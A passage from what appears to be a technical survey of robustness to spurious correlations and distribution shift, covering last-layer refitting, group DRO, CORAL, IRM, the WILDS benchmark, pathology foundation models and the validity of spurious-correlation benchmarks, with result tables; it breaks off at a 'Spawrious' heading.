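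To measure what a network uses, Chew and Wang replaced one half of a Dominoes image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. Let $E_{\text{core}}$ be the change when they replaced the core half and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change when they replaced the digit. The core feature's share of influence is the average of

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}$$

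The share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after deep feature reweighting, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation. Refitting the last layer therefore removed less than half of the proxy's excess influence. Chew and Wang then replaced the averaging step with a small module that learns which regions to attend to, and trained it together with the last layer, which raised the share to 95.2%.

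Accuracy improved much less. In networks without pretraining, minority-group accuracy rose from 75.6% with deep feature reweighting to 79.0% with the new module on Dominoes, and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. The module did not help when the proxy was the colour of the digit itself, because the two features then occupy the same pixels.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reported mixed features in a medical task. They used skin-lesion photographs in which many benign images, but no malignant ones, contain a coloured patch. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to build balanced validation and test sets.

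| Group | Ordinary training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues examined which image regions activated individual features. Some features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The refitted layer still gave weight to some of these features. Le and colleagues conclude that the network remained susceptible to the patch, but caution that such activation maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

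The accuracies support the conclusion in a different way. Before refitting, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant images. Afterwards, the network classified malignant images much more accurately with a pasted patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to treat pasted patches, which could look different from real ones, as a sign of cancer. Part of the change probably has nothing to do with patches. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so refitting on balanced classes would make the network more likely to predict "malignant". That would explain why accuracy rose on malignant images and fell on benign ones.

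In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments, refitting the last layer was much less effective than training the entire network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by surface texture, and when texture and shape indicate different classes, they follow shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

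### When ordinary training loses the core feature

Ordinary training can also make the core feature harder to recover than it was in the pretrained network, if that feature is noisier than the proxy. In the linear model of Ye and colleagues, if the core feature's noise has twice the standard deviation of the proxy's, the core feature gets 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 of the weight and the proxy gets 0.8. In the simplest case, the network has combined the two into a single feature, and refitting can only rescale that feature. Restoring the core feature's weight to 1 means multiplying by 5, which also raises the proxy's weight to 4. Because the proxy is no longer related to the label in the new data, this adds a lot of noise to the output.

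If the core feature is less noisy than the spurious feature, the error after refitting is provably at most about twice the best achievable. If the core feature is noisier, the error can grow with the ratio of the two variances.

They tested this by flipping some of the training and refitting labels in Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of images. With no labels flipped, ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy after refitting by 1.8 points over the pretrained features. With 6% flipped, training lowered accuracy, and with 10% flipped, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The groups in this experiment were defined by background alone, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

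The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps a frozen summary of the pretrained features and trains further features alongside it. With 10% of labels flipped, it scored 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. The frozen summary alone scored 93.1%, so the extra training did not help at that noise level.

Without pretraining, an almost perfect proxy can keep a network from learning the core feature at all. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the weights for the core feature grow only slightly beyond their random starting values, so a refitted last layer would have little of that feature to use. Deep feature reweighting works best when separate neurons encode the proxy and the core feature, as they did in simulations where the proxy had more exceptions.

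### What the refitting data must contain

Some researchers had reported that refitting helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that ordinary training squeezes each class's features towards a single point and that refitting on new examples, which are not squeezed together, finds a boundary with a wider margin. The squeezing did not occur within the usual training time, and the refitted classifiers were still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

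Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the held-out data used for refitting, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave a significant improvement only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it made the network worse when the held-out data were less balanced. The earlier gains on Waterbirds had come from refitting on half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

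Methods that refit without group labels also balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. This favours minority examples as long as they are the ones the network gets wrong. Just Train Twice relies on the same assumption.

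When the refitting set is small, the usual weights may also be too low. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses this for unbalanced classes. If 20% of the examples are in the rare class, the usual weight for each is 4. In their model, equalizing the errors takes a weight of 7 when there are five examples per feature. With two and a half examples per feature or fewer, no weight equalizes them.

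The first stage of training can work without examples that contradict the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every minority image from the training set, trained networks on the rest, and then refitted the last layer on a balanced set that included the removed images. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result was 8 points better than training on all the images and refitting on a balanced subset of them, probably because the first network could not memorize images of blond men that it had never seen. But the second stage still needed those images. If the proxy also matches the label throughout the refitting data, a classifier that relies on the proxy fits those data perfectly, so refitting does not favor the core feature.

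## Do the methods help with distribution shifts that occur in practice?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks with a known proxy and a group label for every image. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected ten datasets to test training methods on shifts that occur in practice, such as a move to a new hospital. Group DRO outperformed ordinary training on only one of the ten.

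### Ten datasets

Each example in WILDS has an input, a label and a domain, which records where the example came from. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose datasets that met three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The split between training and test data had to reflect a real use. The training data had to cover several domains, so that a method had a chance to learn what varies between them.

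| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domains | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in camera-trap photos | Cameras | Domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue in microscope slides | Hospitals | Domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment given to cells | Experimental batches | Domain generalization |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of biochemical tests | Molecular structures | Domain generalization |
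| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads in photos | Places and times | Domain generalization |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Groups of people mentioned | Subpopulation shift |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Years and regions | Both |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Both |
| Amazon | Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewers | Both |
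| Py150 | Next word of computer code | Code repositories | Both |

Domain generalization means performing well on domains that were absent from training. In a subpopulation shift, as in Waterbirds, only the proportions of the domains change. If $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training and test distributions are two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

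The training mixture includes none of the test domains in domain generalization and all of them in a subpopulation shift.

### Measuring the drop

Koh and colleagues recommend measuring how much a distribution shift lowers performance by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. The usual method compares a model's score on held-out data from the training domains with its score on the test domains, but a lower score on the test domains may only mean that those domains are harder.

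A model trained on photographs of European wheat fields found 77.1% of wheat heads correctly in new European pictures and 51.2% in pictures from other continents, a drop of 26 points. Koh and colleagues then trained a second model, replacing part of the training set with half of the test pictures, and scored both models on the other half. The second model reached 63.3% and the original 49.6%. The shift therefore accounted for about 14 of the 26 points, and much of the rest was probably because wheat is harder to pick out in the test regions, for example where it grows more densely.

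This comparison requires labelled data from the test domains, which is often scarce, so Koh and colleagues had to use the simpler comparison for several datasets.

### Tumours at a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model decides whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies validation data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most different. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and earlier work had identified staining as the main source of variation.

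With ordinary training, accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The 93.2% and 70.3% figures come from different test data, and the patches behind the higher figure came from the same slides as the training patches. For a fairer comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. By this measure, the shift lowers accuracy by about 12 points, and the true effect is probably larger, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital's work.

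Results at the test hospital also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well there, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them.

The failure in Camelyon17 differs from the one that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays, where the hospital predicted the label. Half of each hospital's patches in Camelyon17 contain tumour, so knowing the hospital does not help a network guess the label. But a colour that indicates a tumour at one hospital may indicate something else at another.

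### Toxic comments

CivilComments has about 450,000 comments on online articles, each rated for toxicity by crowd workers. Koh and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups by combining the toxicity label with a mention of one of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the group where it was least accurate.

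The model had more trouble catching toxic comments, which are a minority of the data, than avoiding the expected error of flagging harmless comments that mention groups such as Muslims. For example, it caught only 57.4% of toxic comments that mentioned other religions. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% without using information about who the comments mentioned, so much of the original gap was due to class imbalance.

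The 92.2% and 56.0% figures also come from different test data. Koh and colleagues note that some groups may be harder to classify because people disagree more about what is toxic. They could not check this by training on one group at a time, because the groups were too small.

### CORAL and invariant risk minimization

Koh and colleagues tested group DRO and two methods that add a penalty to the ordinary loss. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, penalizes differences between domains in the statistics of a network's last-layer features. For two domains with feature means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, the penalty has the form

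$$\lambda \left( \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert C_1 - C_2 \rVert^2 \right)$$

If a feature responds to purple stain and one hospital's slides are more purple, the feature's average will differ between hospitals, and CORAL's penalty pushes the network towards other features. The penalty can also discourage useful features when the domains differ in how common the condition is. In Zech's data, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital system than at another, so a perfect pneumonia detector would have different averages at the two, and CORAL would penalize it.

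Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which did well on both versions of Lin and colleagues' coloured digits, looks instead for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. In the version where shape was the core feature, colour matched the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, while shape matched it 75% of the time in both. The best score to give for a matching colour is the log odds, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first domain and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single score is best in both. For shape, the best score is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. A common version of IRM measures this by multiplying the network's output $f_\theta$ by a number w, fixed at 1, and checking whether changing w would reduce the loss in any domain:

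$$\min_\theta \; \sum_d \left[ L_d(\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_d(w f_\theta)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

A network that uses only shape can bring the penalty to zero. One that uses only colour can't, unless it ignores colour altogether.

### Results on the ten datasets

The table compares the three methods' scores on the shifted test data with those of ordinary training. The in-distribution column gives Koh and colleagues' reference score for ordinary training without the shift.

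| Dataset | In-distribution | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
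| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Most scores are accuracies in percent. OGB-MolPCBA uses average precision, PovertyMap uses a correlation, and iWildCam uses macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones. The in-distribution figure for wheat comes from half of the test set.

The methods improved results only on CivilComments, apart from a small gain for CORAL on iWildCam, and on CivilComments simply rebalancing the data did about as well. CORAL and IRM scored about the same as sampling the groups equally without a penalty (66.2%). Group DRO scored 70.0% and balancing the labels scored 69.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. On several datasets, tuning selected the weakest penalty available for CORAL and IRM.

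Group DRO can help with a subpopulation shift, but it may not help with other shifts because it guards only against new mixtures of the training groups. For example, comments that mention Muslims belong to a group the model has trained on, so giving that group more weight can help. But slides from a fifth hospital are not a mixture of slides from the first three, so doing better on the hardest of those three may not help on the fifth.

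Even when groups are labelled, it can be unclear which one is at risk. On satellite images from before 2013, a model trained in the ordinary way had 69.1% accuracy in Africa, one of its two best regions. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, while it stayed above 55% in every other region. Koh and colleagues ran group DRO with years as the groups. Using regions would probably not have helped much either, because the earlier scores gave no sign that Africa needed extra weight.

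### Disparities without a shift

Koh and colleagues also examined datasets that they left out of WILDS. One recorded about 500,000 stops in which New York police suspected a pedestrian of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict whether the pedestrian had a weapon from what the officer knew before the stop. With the threshold set to catch 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 18.3% of Hispanic and 13.5% of Black pedestrians.

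Koh and colleagues conclude that group DRO would be unlikely to help with this disparity, although it looks like the sort that the method should reduce. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so they were not rare in the training data. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, using the same number of examples, its precision for that group was 13.1%, slightly lower than before. They conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. They also stress that they oppose stop-and-frisk, with or without machine learning.

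A low score on one group is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on a proxy or has seen too few examples. WILDS also can't show how often real shifts cause large drops in performance, because its designers chose shifts that do. They found little or no drop on a set of driving images and only modest drops for many other ways of splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews.

### Adding unlabelled data

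A hospital with no labelled slides for a new task usually has plenty of unlabelled ones. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. This update, WILDS 2.0, kept the labelled data and test sets unchanged.

They tested three families of methods. The first, which includes CORAL, matches features across domains. Self-training methods use a model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled data, then train on them. FixMatch updates these labels at every step, while Noisy Student finishes training one model before using it to label data for the next. Pre-training methods learn from the unlabelled data before any training on labels. SwAV, for example, trains a network to assign altered copies of the same picture to the same cluster.

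On most datasets, these methods did no better than ordinary training. The implementations probably worked, since all except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches. The table shows the results on the three image-classification tasks, using the same measures as before.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
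| Ordinary training with altered images | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary training with true labels for the added data | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

The large gains on Camelyon17 depended on information about the shift. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, which imitates differences in staining, accounted for much of the improvement from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV came within a point of its in-distribution score of 92.3%, but it had trained on unlabelled patches from the test hospital. No comparable alteration was available for text or molecules, and no method helped on either. The last row shows that the added images contained much more useful information than any method extracted without labels.

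### Accuracy on the line

If robust training seldom helps, ordinary improvements in accuracy might. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the training distribution. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a line, after a rescaling with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹:

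$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b$$

For the satellite images in FMoW, the fit had an R² of 0.984, where 1 would mean every model lay on the line. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different regularization mostly moved models along the line. A method improves robustness in a stronger sense only if it moves a model above the line.

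Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weights θ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the class centres in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the move hardly affects the classifier. The shift therefore multiplies the rescaled accuracy by α/γ, whatever θ is. If α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

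Spurious correlations violate the assumption that the direction of the shift is random. On Waterbirds, the shift affects the feature that networks rely on. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy there while slightly lowering average accuracy, whereas the linear trend between the two would predict that they rise or fall together.

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the test hospital. Strongly altering the training images reduced this variation but did not remove it. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the fits were looser (R² of 0.881 and 0.536). On FMoW, pretraining raised accuracy but left the models on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with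 new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

### When the relation to the label changes

In most image benchmarks, a shift changes the pictures but not the right answer for a given picture, as when scans of tumours come from a different hospital. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that this is less common in tables of data about people or traffic, because the tables leave out things that affect the outcome. They built a benchmark, WhyShift, mainly from US census and traffic records, and separated changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and label. In at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or periods with a large drop in accuracy, a change in this relation accounted for most of the drop.

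A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues attribute 89% of that loss to a change in how income relates to the model's inputs. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong traces part of the loss to language, since the two places have different official languages and the original model had no information about which languages a person spoke. Adding that information to the Californian training data improved predictions in Puerto Rico.

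When a shift changes the relation between inputs and labels, a model's accuracy on the original data is a poor guide to its accuracy on the shifted data. A linear fit between models' accuracy in California and in Puerto Rico had an R² of only 0.191, compared with 0.841 for an artificial shift from younger to older Californians that changed only the distribution of inputs. The best model in one place may have to be worse in another. No training method that uses data only from the first place can fix this, because the two places can require different predictions for people with identical records.

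*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), extended the comparison to 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, mattered more than the set of distributions that a robust method guarded against. This is only indirect evidence about group DRO, because many of the robust methods define that set by distance from the training data instead of by labelled groups.

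### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Starting from models pretrained on huge datasets has not closed the gap on WILDS between performance on the training distribution and performance on shifted data. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tested CLIP on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW. CLIP did poorly on both without further training, and fine-tuning helped a great deal. However, WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, improved performance less on the shifted data than on the training distribution. The paper's own fine-tuning method scored highest on the shifted iWildCam data.

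Adapting a pretrained model can also make it more dependent on familiar surroundings. *WildIng* (2026) tested several CLIP-type models on the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues' study. Models with adapters, small trainable modules added to a network, did worse on the unfamiliar pictures than the same models without them. High scores on the standard domain-generalization benchmarks may overstate progress. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the models' pretraining data included similar images.

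The most detailed recent evidence comes from pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on unlabelled tissue slides, often from many hospitals. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The features of every model strongly encoded the medical centre, and the centre was easier to predict from the features than the type of cancer. A classifier need not use that information, but when classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer for another, the errors were linked to images of the wrong cancer from the same centre as the misclassified image.

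More training data seems to help. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). None was fully robust. Standardizing stain colours and correcting features for each centre, even together, did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models so that their features reflect tissue and cancer type more than medical centre, and *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) examines how far the bias carries over into predictions for whole slides.

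Standard remedies have also failed on classifiers built from language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven on detectors of malicious prompts. None raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by more than 0.7 points, although the gap for one model was 8.4 points.

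## Do the benchmarks agree on which methods work?

Most of the methods did well on Waterbirds, but few helped on WILDS. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that benchmarks often rank the methods in different orders. Methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 classes of objects in six kinds of surroundings. Deep feature reweighting came first on Waterbirds and second-to-last on NICO++.

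These scores come from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records by training more than 10,000 models. Its analysis suggests that the benchmarks disagree partly because their datasets contain different kinds of shift.

### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues describe an input as a core feature plus attributes, a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

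$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. The middle factor is large when an attribute is much more common with one label than with others, which is a spurious correlation. The last factor is the frequency of the label, and the data have class imbalance if some labels are rare. An attribute can also be rare across all labels, which they call attribute imbalance. If an attribute never appears in training, the model needs attribute generalization.

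To see what helps with each, they trained the features and the final classifier separately and balanced the data for one or the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
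| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier's data helps a lot with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but no method helps with attributes that are missing from training. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ordinary training doesn't learn good enough features under attribute imbalance, but a gain of 1.1 is weak evidence for that.

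The starkest disagreement that Bell and colleagues found is between a benchmark that tests only for spurious correlation and NICO++, which also tests whether a method works on groups it hasn't seen, because at least one of its groups has no training images. The NICO++ scores are also noisy. Its 17,483 test images are spread over 360 groups, or about 49 per group, and the worst group may be much smaller. When Yang and colleagues ran the methods without any group labels, deep feature reweighting had the highest score on both datasets.

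They also question using worst-group accuracy as the only measure of success. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. For example, a model that flags more chest X-rays as diseased will miss fewer sick patients, but more of the patients it flags will be healthy.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. First, ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, which they measure by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. Second, the benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Third, it should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

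To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained in the ordinary way, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with rare groups weighted more heavily. If the reweighted model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a picture's correct label and the ordinary model assigns 0.2, that picture's value is ln 4, or about 1.39. When they altered Waterbirds, K changed as it should, rising when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds and falling when they added noise to the backgrounds.

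They then plotted how well each benchmark agreed with the others against the difference in K. For a valid benchmark, agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the last column of the table shows how steeply it falls.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
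| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues made two of these datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it had the same K and validity as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants has no proxy that a network can easily use, so it should fail on convergent validity, and it did. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet pictures, failed all three requirements. But Bell and colleagues give no numerical cutoffs, and MetaShift passed with a spread across methods only slightly larger than ImageNetBG's.

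MultiNLI, which had provided the clearest evidence that group DRO's adaptive weights beat simple balancing, also failed on convergent validity. Group DRO came first when Bell and colleagues averaged scores over all the benchmarks, but when they averaged over only the valid ones, the best method was resampling, which draws rare examples more often.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests, because most of the other benchmarks consist of images, and Bell and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that K can't be compared between an image network and a language model. Researchers have kept using MultiNLI, for example in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (late 2025).

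### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the practitioner's own. One of these was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the method that each strategy picked.

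| New dataset | Best on average (group DRO) | Best on valid benchmarks (resampling) | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Coloured digits | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
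| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.50 | 72.33 | 71.85 |

The advice is sensible, but this test gives it little support. Following the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight benchmarks, counting a tie on NICO++, but most of the gains were under one point. On MetaShift it scored almost eight points lower than resampling, and always using resampling would have worked slightly better on average. Waterbirds and Citybirds are also each other's closest match, and few practitioners will have a benchmark that close to their own problem.

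### Ordinary training under equal conditions

An earlier comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), found hardly any difference between domain generalization methods when they all used the same network and the same tuning. Its testbed, DomainBed, included nine methods, seven image datasets and three rules for choosing settings, and the experiments involved training 45,900 networks.

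When settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best method, and 65.5% for group DRO. Under all three rules for choosing settings, no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning. *ERM++* (2023) later improved ordinary training and outperformed all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed.

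In some cases, the rule for choosing settings mattered more than the method. On coloured digits, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when settings were chosen using data from the training domains. Choosing them with data from the test domain raised the scores to 70.2% and 58.5%, respectively. So invariant risk minimization could help, but only if data from the domain where the model would be used was already available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

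DomainBed provides limited evidence about Waterbirds, because its version of group DRO gives more weight to the hardest domain, such as sketches, and does not form groups from labels and proxies. Among its datasets, only the coloured digits had a deliberately built spurious correlation. But *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) reports something similar for spurious correlations in images. Ordinary training with altered images was a strong baseline, and balancing the groups could beat existing methods.

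### Faults in the datasets

Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the images. A method that balances those groups perfectly can leave part of the correlation in place, and worst-group accuracy over the same groups may not reveal what remains.

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the images in CUB, the source of the birds, have the wrong species label. Many of these mistakes probably do no harm in Waterbirds, since a gull mistaken for another gull is still a waterbird. The string match that labelled the Western Meadowlark a waterbird is more damaging. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) also lists the Eastern Towhee and the Western Wood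 Pewee as water birds, and both names contain "tern". If the three species have the usual 59 or so pictures each, about one in fifteen images labelled "waterbird" shows a landbird. A network trained on the dataset can learn these exceptions, but a general model that relies on the meaning of "waterbird" will be marked wrong when it correctly calls these birds landbirds.

*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports that 15 of 100 random CelebA images had wrong tags when checked by hand. The error rate varies a lot by tag. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that 17% of the people tagged as grey-haired were not, while 4% of those without the tag should have had it. These figures are not for blond hair, but even a small error rate could matter a great deal there. If annotators had tagged 1% of the non-blond men as blond,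 those men would make up about half of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set.

### Spawrious

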